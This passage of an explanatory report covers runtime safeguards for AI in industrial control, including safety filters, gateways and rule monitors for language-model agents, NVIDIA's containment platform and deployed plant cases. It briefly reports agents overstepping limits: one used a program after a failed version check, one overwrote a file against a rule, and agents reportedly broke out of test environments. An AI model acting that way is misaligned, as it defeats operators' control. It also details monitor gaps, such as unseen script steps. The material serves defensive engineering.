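The filter's planning horizon limits what it can allow. With a 13-second horizon, the delay takes up 3 seconds, so the valve has time to close only if the inflow starts at 0.05 or less. The filter would reject any higher inflow, even with an empty tank, because the valve could not close within the horizon. A horizon of at least 23 seconds removes this restriction.

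Mehmood and colleagues build their Black-Box Simplex design around the stored plan. Neither the AI nor the backup controller has to be proven safe. The backup proposes a plan that begins with the AI's command, and the decision module simulates the plan to check whether it keeps the system safe indefinitely. If it does, the new plan replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps following the stored plan. The first stored plan is safe and each replacement is also safe, so a safe plan is always available. In one simulation, 15 aircraft had to cross a circle at the same time. Two collided under the neural networks alone, but with the filter all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

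A plan has to end in a state where the process can safely stay. The tank can safely stay as it is once the valve is closed. For a reactor that produces its own heat, stopping the feed isn't enough, and the plan would have to end with the cooling running.

Ordinary predictive filters may fail to find a plan. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared one with a filter whose parameters come from training instead of a plant model. They simulated four connected tanks and added random noise to a conventional controller's commands. Without a filter, the levels or commands broke their limits in up to 49% of steps. Each filter prevented every violation. The predictive filter changed the commands less, but it needed about 2.6 million arithmetic operations per step, while the trained filter needed 21,500.

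The predictive filter did much worse on a cart that balances a pole. At the highest noise level, it found no plan at all. At a lower noise level, when the cart had to follow a moving target, it broke the limits in 68% of steps with the filter, compared with 23% without any filter. Yin and colleagues attribute the cases without a plan to the filter's short horizon, but the filter also relied on a simplified linear model of the cart. Their own trained filter had no violations, but their theorem for proving it safe covers only linear systems, so the theorem would not apply to the cart.

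### Comparing the methods

Hess and colleagues apply three filters to the same simulated car, which starts 8 m from an obstacle and approaches it at 6 m per second with a controller that never brakes. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m per second each second. The switching filter brakes fully when the car is 3.6 m from the obstacle. With their settings, the barrier function starts braking at 6.6 m, gently at first. The predictive filter behaves almost like the switching filter but doesn't require anyone to compute the safe set. However, it plans only 1.5 seconds ahead, so it has no plan for stopping the car from speeds above 7.5 m per second.

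| | Switching | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work during operation | A comparison or a short formula | A small optimisation | A simulation or a larger optimisation |
| Work beforehand | Backup controller and its region | A valid function *h* | A plant model and a small final region |
| Usable states | The region proved in advance | The region proved in advance | All states with a plan inside the horizon |
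| Intervention | Late and complete | Early and gradual | Late, as small as the plan allows |
| Rapid switching | Likely without a margin for the return | Mostly avoided | Possible when it alternates between new and stored plans |

A barrier function can intervene early when there is no need. Suppose 0.03 cubic metres per second flow steadily out of the tank and the AI is supposed to hold the level at 2.8 m. At that level the original cap allows an inflow of only 0.02 cubic metres per second, so the level sinks to 2.7 m, where the cap equals the outflow. The cap is this low because it is always designed for a blocked outlet, even when the outlet is open. The switching filter is designed for the same case, but at an inflow of 0.03 it would not intervene below about 2.8 m. Engineers could relax the cap by measuring the outflow, but the filter would then also have to handle an outlet that blocks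 a second after the measurement.

How much computing time matters depends on the process. An ordinary processor takes some milliseconds to do a few million operations, which is fast enough for a tank checked every second but too slow for the microgrid. The worst-case time matters more than the average, since an optimisation can occasionally take much longer than usual. The computation is harder still for plants that behave differently in different modes. *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026) explains that filters for such plants usually have to solve a problem that mixes continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices, and proposes a filter that needs only simple arithmetic and comparisons. The tank's rule of passing the smaller of two numbers is a calculation of this kind.

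A filter acts on one of the four risk factors from the hazard analysis, the probability that a dangerous event is not brought under control. Hess and colleagues argue that it can formally reduce this probability to zero, but only if the model, the limits and the measurements are all correct, and in practice they are never exactly correct. They also warn that certifying the safe region can take as much effort as validating the controller would have.

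### When engineers have only a rough model

Engineers rarely have exact equations for a process plant. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts from a linear approximation and learns what it leaves out while the process runs. The team, from the equipment maker ABB and the Swedish university KTH, simulated three connected water tanks, each with a controllable outlet valve. All levels had to stay between 45% and 87%.

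A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, estimates how the real tanks differ from the linear model. The filter then takes a conventional controller's command and looks for the closest command that still makes a Lyapunov function shrink, even if the model is wrong by the whole margin. As data accumulate, the margin narrows and the certified region can grow. In a simpler example with two quantities, the region grew by 28% over twelve rounds.

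Without the filter, the level in the third tank fell to 44.8%, just below the 45% limit, while the controller was aiming for 45.2%. With the filter, Tonini and colleagues recorded no violations in five rounds of about 2,000 seconds. The comparison shows only a modest benefit, because the unfiltered violation was small and the target was so close to the limit. The filter was also conservative. For the first tank, the first certified region allowed levels from 18.2 to 26.8 cm, less than half of the permitted range of 12 to 30 cm. For the third tank, the region extended down to 11.4 cm, which is below the permitted minimum and should not happen in a certified region.

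The margins also need checking. They should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but with one common setting they did so only 54% of the time for the second tank. The exact calculation took 66 seconds per prediction, far too long for a controller that acts every second, so the researchers recommend an approximation that takes about 0.03 seconds. When no command satisfies the safety condition, the optimisation may violate it at a penalty, and the guarantee does not hold for that step.

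Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only a probability for each step. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the risk that builds up over a long run. At one step per second, a one-in-a-million risk per step can add up to more than 8% in a day.

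## How is a command checked just before it takes effect?

A safety filter can cut a requested inflow from 0.09 to 0.04 cubic metres per second, but a runtime mechanism usually has to either release or refuse a discrete command such as "restart the conveyor" or "start the next batch". Language-model agents mostly send discrete commands, because each tool call is a separate request. A model may take about a second to produce a command, which may then wait much longer for an operator to approve it. A check therefore has to establish both that the agent is allowed to send the command and that the command is still acceptable when the equipment carries it out.

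### Instructions and enforcement

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its prompt, for example "never restart the line while it is paused", but then no device between the model and the conveyor checks commands against that limit. The model generates each command from the instruction, the task, the sensor readings and any documents it has opened. Its commands usually follow the instruction, but if it outputs a restart while the line is paused, the conveyor starts.

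In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in the packages of instructions and tools that software companies publish for agents. They confirmed that 34 of 216 runs broke a policy. In one, the instructions told the agent to stop if a certain program was missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, did not get the required result, and used the program anyway. Another agent overwrote a file despite a rule never to do so. Some of the 34 cases came from contradictory or incomplete instructions rather than disobedience. None did any damage, because the researchers had replaced the external programs with stand-ins that only logged each call.

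An agent may also report that an operator has approved a restart. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement is not evidence of approval. The check has to read the approval from the system where the operator entered it.

### From the model's output to the log

Enforcement needs a chain of ordinary software between the model and the controller:

1. **Typed command.** The agent has to submit its request in a fixed form that names the action, the equipment and the values. A program rejects anything else, so "please get the line moving again" never reaches the controller. The form that D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues propose in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also excludes unknown fields, because a limit in a field that no program reads would have no effect.
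2. **Rule check.** A program outside the model compares the command with the rules. *ActGov* (2026) first checks whether the current task requires this tool at all, then whether this particular call breaks a rule. It uses a language model only to extract facts, such as where a value came from, and leaves the verdict to fixed rules.
3. **Permission.** If the command passes, the program issues a permission for that one command, preferably with an expiry time.
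4. **Release.** A gateway sends the command to the controller. The agent must have no other route, because a runtime control can only evaluate actions that pass the point where engineers put it, as *guardscope* (2026) notes.
5. **Log.** The software records refused requests, released commands and confirmed effects separately. If the gateway has released a restart but the controller has not reported back, the log should not show that the conveyor is running.

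The checks can be short Python conditions on a call's values and the contents of a database, as in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). The paper finds that blocking calls that fail these checks can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because a wrong entry may otherwise make the rest of the task impossible.

### NVIDIA's platform

On 28 September 2026, the chip company NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which covers much of this chain. NVIDIA (2026) says the platform is needed because agents had recently broken out of test environments. It compares the platform to a web browser, which became safe by isolating each page instead of trusting the page's code. The Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia is touting a software tool to contain runaway AI* quotes a company vice president as telling reporters, "An agent cannot be expected to fully police its own behavior."

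NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page describes the main component, which is open-source software. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated workspace that sends all its network traffic through a supervisor program. The supervisor denies access by default and can allow a read while blocking a write through the same interface. Read-only access would limit an agent in the tank plant to giving advice. The supervisor also keeps passwords out of the sandbox. Another program uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's boundaries, and gives an example of a violation if it doesn't.

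A second component, Sentry, runs on a separate network processor. In NVIDIA's server design, this processor sits on the path between the agent and its model, so Sentry can monitor the agent independently and quarantine it. Sentry needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

There is little evidence so far that shows how well the platform works. NVIDIA promises containment within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details of what that means. The computer scientist Somesh Jha told reporters that the software might block useful actions, and that only case studies could show how well NVIDIA balances containing agents with letting them do useful work. Companies also have to write their own rules. Access permissions determine whether an agent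 may use the restart command, but a plant also needs to check whether the line is paused right now. Quarantining an agent does not recall a command that has already reached the controller.

### Rules about single commands and whole histories

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing more specific rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule could stop the agent (the response) if it tries to restart the conveyor (the trigger) while the line is paused (the condition). The software can also ask a person, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider is a poor choice for a hard limit because it leaves the decision with the model.

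They tested the language on household robot tasks, some of them dangerous, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in any one category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs from a coding agent and prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds in the robot and coding tests, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole agent run.

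Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did worse than the handwritten rules for known risks, preventing violations in only five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its household rules banned all pouring, including watering plants, and another allowed a kettle full of wine to be put on the stove. Having a model draft rules can save engineers time, but they need to review the drafts.

Some violations can be detected only by looking at earlier steps. Suppose an agent must have a new temperature profile validated before loading it into a reactor's controller. Loading a profile is a permitted action, but it breaks the rule if that particular profile hasn't passed validation, even if an older one has. VIGIL, which Li and colleagues built, therefore records all tool calls with their files and values. Before each new call, it checks whether the call would break a rule given that record, using a solver,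 a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with other systems on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a rule. The Progent system permits only listed tool calls.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

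On another benchmark, where a single action usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec did almost as well as VIGIL. VIGIL's advantage is therefore mostly in rules about sequences of actions, although its own developers ran the comparison. VIGIL can also miss steps that never appear as tool calls. In one run, the agent started a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check the rule required between those steps. VIGIL recorded only the call that started the script.

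VIGIL uses a language model to translate written rules into logic, and some false alarms came from this translation. In one case the model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment. The translation takes about 4 seconds and the check takes 0.27 seconds. Engineers could save the translated rules and review them before use. They would also have to reduce the false alarms, which affected one harmless run in ten.

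### Combining several monitors

Checking the order of events may require quite different software from checking the text of a message. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, gives each monitor only the data it needs and converts the monitor's verdict to a common form. The gateway blocks a command if any mandatory monitor rejects it.

In Ferrando's test, two monitors checked the requests of an agent that repaired computer faults and sent reports. The first allowed a repair only if an approval had come within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also rejected reports marked as secret. The second checked each report's address and text. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they blocked all six and none of the safe requests. Ferrando designed the requests to show that both monitors are necessary, so the result does not indicate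 how often agents make unsafe requests.

The monitor's data must also identify what each approval refers to. When Ferrando removed the incident number from that data, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. In a plant, an approval to restart line 1 must not count for line 2. Enforcing time limits would also require clock times, because an agent's six steps might take a second or an hour.

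Ferrando proves that such a gateway prevents unsafe effects if every effect passes through it, a mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe effect, any rejection or monitor failure blocks the command, and the state that the gateway checks does not change before the command takes effect. The last condition is hard to meet in a plant, where operators and other programs act at the same time.

Conditions can also change while a machine is carrying out a command. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated trials of a robot with a checking layer. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, about as many as simpler systems that checked only before an action began. But when conditions drifted during an action, the simpler systems detected none of the violations. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3% and cut the share of cases in which the robot continued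 unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

None of these results come from plant equipment. AgentSpec and VIGIL were tested on benchmarks and recorded runs, the effects in Ferrando's work were entries in a computer's memory, and Qin and colleagues used a simulated robot. The launch coverage of NVIDIA's platform mentions no industrial trial.

### When the plant changes on the way

D'Agati and colleagues use the term "execution gap" for the release of a command that was acceptable when the agent decided on it but no longer is. In their example, the conveyor at an assembly station is standing still while the station waits for work. The line is in run mode, so an agent decides to restart the conveyor. While the command is on its way, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still correctly formed and the agent is still authorised to send it, but it would now start machinery near someone's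 hands.

They divide the command's journey into five moments:

1. **Decision.** The model outputs the restart command, assuming that the line is in run mode and the robot's gripper is open.
2. **Validation.** A program called XAIR checks the command's form and age and whether both assumptions hold.
3. **Last check.** Just before release, the gateway has the assumptions and the age checked again.
4. **Release.** The gateway sends the command towards the controller.
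5. **Effect.** The controller starts the conveyor.

The command carries its assumptions and a deadline, so XAIR can recheck them. But an agent might leave out an important assumption. When the researchers omitted the one about run mode, XAIR released every restart despite the pause. Operators can prevent this by giving each type of command mandatory conditions that the agent cannot remove. With such a condition, XAIR blocked all of these restarts.

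### Why a copy of the plant's state is not enough

The line's PLC controls whether the line is paused, and XAIR reads a copy of that state from a database. Suppose the copy is 5 milliseconds behind, the last check takes place 10 milliseconds after the agent submits the command, and the conveyor starts 20 milliseconds after submission. If the operator pauses the line at 4 milliseconds, the copy shows the pause at 9 and the gateway rejects the command. If the operator pauses it between 5 and 20 milliseconds, the copy still shows run mode at the last check, and the conveyor starts even though the line is paused.

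Faster computers would shorten this unprotected interval but can't remove it, because the copy takes time to update and the command takes time to arrive. Even for changes that other programs write directly to the database, D'Agati and colleagues measured 1 to 2 milliseconds between the last check and the release, and about 4 milliseconds on small computer boards. They also tried combining the check and the permission in a single database operation. That produces an exact log of whether the permission or the change came first, but it does not shorten the interval.

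### Checking inside the controller

To leave no gap between the last check and the action, the programmable logic controller (PLC) has to make the check. In each cycle, called a scan, a PLC reads its inputs and then sets its outputs. If it checks the line's mode and starts the conveyor in the same scan, no pause command can come between the two. A pause command that arrives later stops the conveyor in the normal way.

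A conventional interlock can make this check by starting the conveyor only if the line is in run mode. D'Agati and colleagues compare this interlock with a version-conditional command, for which the controller stores a number that increases whenever the line's mode changes. If the number is 41 at XAIR's last check, the gateway sends the instruction "restart, but only if the number is still 41". If the operator has since paused the line, the number is 42 and the controller rejects the command. Web servers and databases have long used similar version checks to avoid overwriting someone else's changes.

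The two methods differ when the operator pauses the line and then resumes it before the command arrives. The line is back in run mode, so the interlock starts the conveyor. But the pause and the restart have each raised the version number, from 41 to 42 and then to 43, so the controller refuses the version-conditional command. Refusing is the cautious choice, since the operator may have removed the part that the agent planned to pick up next, or opened and closed a guard door. If the plant decides that the command is acceptable again once the line resumes, an interlock is sufficient.

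### What the experiments found

D'Agati and colleagues ran their software in six configurations, including a single server, a network of simulated computers, a wide-area connection, a local wireless network and two small boards. In the controller tests, they sent restart commands and paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later. The table gives results from the simulated network.

| Last check | Line paused: conveyor started anyway | Line paused and resumed: conveyor started after the interruption |
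|---|---|---|
| On the copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

In the tests where the line was paused and resumed, the check on the copy let the conveyor start another 277 times during the pause. Every method let through all valid commands in the control runs.

The researchers deliberately timed the pauses to fall close to the command, so the 567 stale starts do not mean that half of all commands would go wrong in a plant. The length and position of the unprotected interval are more informative. On the simulated network, the check missed at least half of the pauses that came 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command. The same was true at 20 to 40 milliseconds on the wireless network, and at 160 to 200 milliseconds, the longest delay tested, over the wide-area connection. The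 zeros largely follow from the design, but they confirm that the version number arrived intact and that the controller used it correctly.

Version numbers also help the gateway when a change is undone before the last check. On the simulated network, the gateway released all 250 commands in this situation without version numbers and none with them. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy program, performed just as well once it received the same version numbers.

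A controller can only protect the state it owns. Suppose the restart also depends on which product the station should build, and a separate production system sets that. The controller then has only a copy of the product choice, and the original can still change in the unprotected interval between the check and the restart.

### Valid commands refused by mistake

A version check refuses a command whenever the number has changed, even if the change was harmless. Suppose relevant updates, meaning those that change the number, arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and *Δ* seconds pass between reading the number and comparing it. The probability of refusing a valid command is then

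1 − e^(−*λΔ*).

With 2 relevant updates per second and a 50-millisecond check, *λΔ* is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, and the check refuses 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of valid commands. A 5-millisecond check would refuse about 1%, while a 50-millisecond check with 20 updates per second would refuse 63%. If the updates arrive at regular intervals, the 9.5% becomes 10%.

D'Agati and colleagues found that the formula fits most of their tests to within 7 percentage points. It fits the tests on small boards to within 13 points, and usually underestimates there.

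Engineers can reduce these refusals by limiting which updates change the version number. The researchers compared three choices in two tests. In the first, another program made 100 irrelevant updates per second on the simulated network. The second replayed pressure readings from a hydraulic test rig. The command in that test required the pressure to stay below a threshold, and every reading met that requirement.

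| The number changes when | Valid commands refused, irrelevant updates | Valid commands refused, pressure readings |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the database changes | 64% | 37% |
| A value that the command depends on changes | 0% | 37% |
| A condition becomes true or false | 0% | 0% |

The last option is the most precise, but the database has to re-evaluate the affected conditions after every update. With 10,000 registered conditions, the database processed only 5 to 11 updates per second in a test that required 100. During the resulting delay, the gateway uses old information.

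The same choice arises inside the controller. In one test, the controller owned three fast-changing measurements as well as the line's mode, with 150 changes per second in total. When a single version number covered all of them, 92% of valid commands did not run. When it covered only the line's mode, the controller refused none of the 800 commands.

How often a command becomes outdated depends mainly on how long it waits. D'Agati and colleagues used a workshop's production log to measure how often a machine's state changed after a possible decision. The state changed within a minute for fewer than 1% of decisions overall, but for 14% of those made at the moment a machine became idle. Within an hour, it changed for between 5% and 43% of decisions, depending on how the workshop scheduled its jobs. A command that has waited for a person's approval therefore needs a fresh check much more than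 one that has spent a few milliseconds on a network. These figures come from a single workshop, so those for other plants may be very different.

### Stops and physical safety

XAIR releases stop commands without checking their age or assumptions, because holding back a stop leaves the line running, whereas holding back a restart usually leaves it standing still. A stop also cancels earlier commands for the same equipment that have not yet passed their last check. In one test, the researchers sent a restart and then a stop up to 60 milliseconds later. The gateway released the restart after the stop in 238 of 330 trials without the cancellation rule, and never with it. Releasing the commands in that order would have set the conveyor moving again.

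The operator's policy determines which commands count as stops, and the agent cannot change it. Engineers have to define stops by their effect on the process, not by the command's name. For example, a command to stop a hot reactor's cooling pump should not bypass the checks.

D'Agati and colleagues state that XAIR checks whether the declared assumptions still hold and does not provide physical safety. Separate safety equipment is still needed to limit force, protect against collisions and provide certified emergency stops. The researchers' controllers were software with no physical inputs or outputs. In a test with OpenPLC, an open-source program that works like a PLC, starting the conveyor only meant writing a number to a register. In that test, about one in six unprotected commands took effect on a paused line, compared with none of 180 with either kind of check in the controller. They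 list a trial with a physical controller on a wired plant network as the next step.

Even a perfect last check applies only to the moment the command takes effect. In the tank plant, an agent might open the inlet provided the outlet is open. If the outlet blocks a second later, the command will have been valid at every check, but the trip or a safety filter will still have to keep the level below 3.0 m.

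## What holds AI within limits in working plants?

Companies that let AI run real process equipment mostly describe simpler safeguards than barrier functions or version-conditional commands. They limit the range of the AI's commands, keep the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, and let operators switch back to conventional control. Most public information about these plants comes from the companies that run them or sell the AI.

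### AI that only advises

Evonik Oxeno, a business of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported in November 2026. The models draw on more than a million precomputed process simulations. Within seconds, they recommend operating conditions that save energy and keep the product within its specifications, which are the design-time limits. The operator provides the runtime safeguard by reviewing each recommendation before adjusting the plant.

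In one distillation process, average daily steam use was 6% lower after operators got a dashboard with these recommendations in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Evonik is also developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically. The AI would then do more than advise, and engineers would need something to replace the operator's review.

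At the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system only warns operators. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, it forecast five potential events in a unit that processes heavy oil residue, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. Without the number of false alarms and missed events, these five successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. Honeywell also estimates benefits of more than $60 million a year at a Nigerian refinery, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*, but this is a forecast for a system it had only just announced.

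### From advice to control at Google

In 2018, Google gave an AI control of the cooling in its data centres. Until then, an AI had recommended settings and managers had decided whether to use them, which cut cooling energy by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, software in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different commands, and chose those that would use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. The local control system then checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

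Some of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list are part of the AI software, which discarded commands when it had low confidence in its predictions of their effects. The local check still worked if that software was wrong. If the AI broke a constraint anyway, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

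Google confined the AI to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings in return. The improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might have been a form of predictive control. The safeguards would work the same way either way.

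### Measured limits in two cooled buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a much more detailed account of an AI's limits. The team, from Google, its AI company DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane, let a program choose set points for the chillers (machines that cool water for air conditioning) at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The program had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on later sensor readings. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

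1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of commands, all within the 59 limits.
2. Several neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 readings for each combination.
3. The program added a safety margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks, and discarded any combination that might break a limit. Suppose the networks predict water at 7.0 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C, and the margin is twice the spread. The program then assumes 7.6 °C, and a limit of 7.5 °C rules the combination out.
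4. From the rest it usually picked the combination with the lowest expected energy use, and sometimes a less certain one to learn from the result.
5. The building's own control system checked the commands and could change them before they reached the equipment.

The program can guarantee the limits on commands, but it can keep readings within their limits only if its predictions are right. At first they were often wrong, because the networks had learned from records of a conventional controller that nearly always acted the same way. They tended to ignore the command and predict from the state of the plant alone, and a network that does this can't predict which command would break a limit. The researchers found the problem by changing set points slightly and checking whether the predictions changed as an engineer would expect.

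Writing down the limits was also difficult. Building managers could recognise a violation but had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some combinations of limits ruled out every possible command, and some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The AI kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did, which may be good enough for shoppers' comfort but would not be for the pressure in a reactor.

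The AI and the conventional controller alternated days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other. This is stronger evidence than a year-to-year comparison. The alternation also meant that the plants returned to conventional control regularly, not only in emergencies.

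### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

In Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa has controlled a distillation column for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, describes how the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, introduced the AI.

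The AI first trained in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain what it did. For the next six months, operators checked each valve setting it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the AI got direct control within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time.

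Yokogawa (2022) reported that in the first test, the AI controlled the process autonomously for 840 hours (35 days) in January and February of that year. No operator took over during the test. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The lack of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence of smooth operation than it seems.

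Over the following year, the AI maintained the level with 40% less steam than manual control had used, according to Yokogawa (2023). The company also listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But it later reported that a new version of the model began operating in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both statements can be true if the old model still worked and the engineers improved it anyway. In that case, though, most of the year's results came from the new version and show little about how well the old one would have controlled the modified plant.

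A case file from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) describes the intended safeguards at an earlier stage, when the AI only advised. Its outputs had to stay within the equipment's safety specifications, a separate rule-based mechanism could correct them, and the interlocks were independent of the AI. The companies set these requirements themselves, and the file does not report how well the AI met them.

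### A refinery and a gas plant

Since January 2024, an AI has run a larger unit at the oil company ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, the crude distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions such as petrol and diesel. ENEOS (2024) says the AI monitors 24 key operating factors, can draw on up to 930 sensors, and adjusts 13 valves at once, including when the refinery switches to a different crude oil. ENEOS developed it with the software company Preferred Networks. The two companies had already put a butadiene unit at the same refinery under AI control a year earlier (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System*, 2023), and both systems are in regular operation (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*).

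ENEOS says that the AI is more stable and efficient than manual operation, but it gives no figure for savings and does not describe the limits on the 13 valves. The FDMA file partly fills this gap by listing the requirements for an earlier system from the same two companies. As in Yokkaichi, these include a safe output range, rule-based correction and independent interlocks. The AI also had to indicate when the plant had left the conditions it was trained on, which amounts to monitoring its operating domain while it runs. The dangerous error is to report new conditions as familiar. The companies wanted to keep its rate below a certain level, but the file does not specify that level.

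The oil company Aramco uses several coordinated AI agents from Yokogawa to remove acid gases at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In this process, a liquid called an amine absorbs carbon dioxide and highly poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and steam then drives both gases out of the liquid. The agents are trained controllers rather than language models. Yokogawa (2025) trained and evaluated them in a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process.

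On limits in operation, Yokogawa says only that it connected the agents to its existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* also reports that the interlocks "remained fully intact" and that engineers used the simulator to test how the agents behave near their limits. Yokogawa's initial results are 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, and far fewer manual interventions. It published these while the detailed evaluation was still under way and did not say what period or control method it was comparing with.

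### Clamps, watchdogs and fallback

Engineers can build most of these runtime limits from a few standard devices, and the tank is enough to show how they work.

A clamp on the set point works like the tank's cap on inflow, but it can be tighter than the equipment requires. If the AI normally needs inflows between 0.02 and 0.06 cubic metres per second, the PLC can hold the set point to that range even though the valve could deliver 0.10. Google's narrow operating range served the same purpose.

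A clamp on the rate of change limits how fast the set point can move. Suppose 0.03 cubic metres per second flow in and out of the tank, the level is 2.0 m, and a faulty AI requests 0.10. Without a clamp, the valve takes 14 seconds to open that far, and about 7 seconds later the level reaches 2.5 m, where the trip closes the valve. If the PLC lets the set point rise by only 0.005 per minute, the level takes about two and a half minutes to reach 2.5 m, which may be enough for an operator to respond to an alarm. The clamp should apply only to increases, because it must not slow down an AI that is trying to close the inlet when the outlet blocks.

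A watchdog detects that the AI has stopped working or lost its connection. The AI might increase a counter every second, and if the counter doesn't change for 3 seconds, the PLC stops using the AI's commands. In that time the level can rise by 0.15 m at most. A controller that sends commands only every five minutes, as Google's did, would need a separate, much faster signal, because the tank can fill in one minute. A watchdog can't detect wrong commands, because an AI that reads a stuck level gauge will keep increasing the counter while the tank overflows.

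When the watchdog or an operator removes the AI, a conventional controller has to take over. To avoid a jolt, it usually starts from the AI's last command and moves gradually to its own. This is harmless in a cooling system, but in a tank filling at full inflow it delays closing the valve. The safety instrumented system's trip therefore has to be able to close the valve regardless of which controller is in charge, which is why that system should stay as it was before the AI was added.

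The companies' descriptions cover these devices unevenly:

| Device | Google, 2018 | Yokkaichi | ENEOS and Preferred Networks, earlier requirements | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the AI's commands | Yes, checked twice | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Limit on rate of change | Only during failover | Not described | Not described | Not described |
| Watchdog | Constant communication with the site | Not described | Not described | Not described |
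| Return to conventional control | Automatic or by operators | By operators | Not described | Not described |
| Separate interlocks or safety system | Not described | Yes | Yes | Existing safety functions |

Where a device is "not described", the plant may still have it. A control system without a watchdog would be unusual, and companies rarely put such details in a press release.

### What the companies leave out

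More seriously, none of the companies that gave an AI direct control of an industrial process or a data centre has said how many commands its clamps cut, how often control went back to the conventional system, or whether the safety system received more demands than before. It is therefore unclear whether the column in Yokkaichi has stayed safe because the clamps often cut the AI's commands or because the AI never exceeded the limits. In the second case, four years of operation have hardly tested the clamps.

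ENEOS Materials reports that the AI has run for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours, without model-related problems. By the rule for failure-free tests, we can be 95% confident that such problems occur less than once in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. This is a good record for a controller that saves steam, but it is far short of the 100,000 hours between failures that HSE lets companies claim for an ordinary control system. The calculation also holds only if the model stayed the same, which it did not. The case for safety in Yokkaichi therefore has to rest on the interlocks and the safety system.

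Companies also choose what to announce. A company that tried an AI in a plant and switched it off after a month would have little reason to announce it, so the published cases probably look better than the average case.

### How much authority should AI have?

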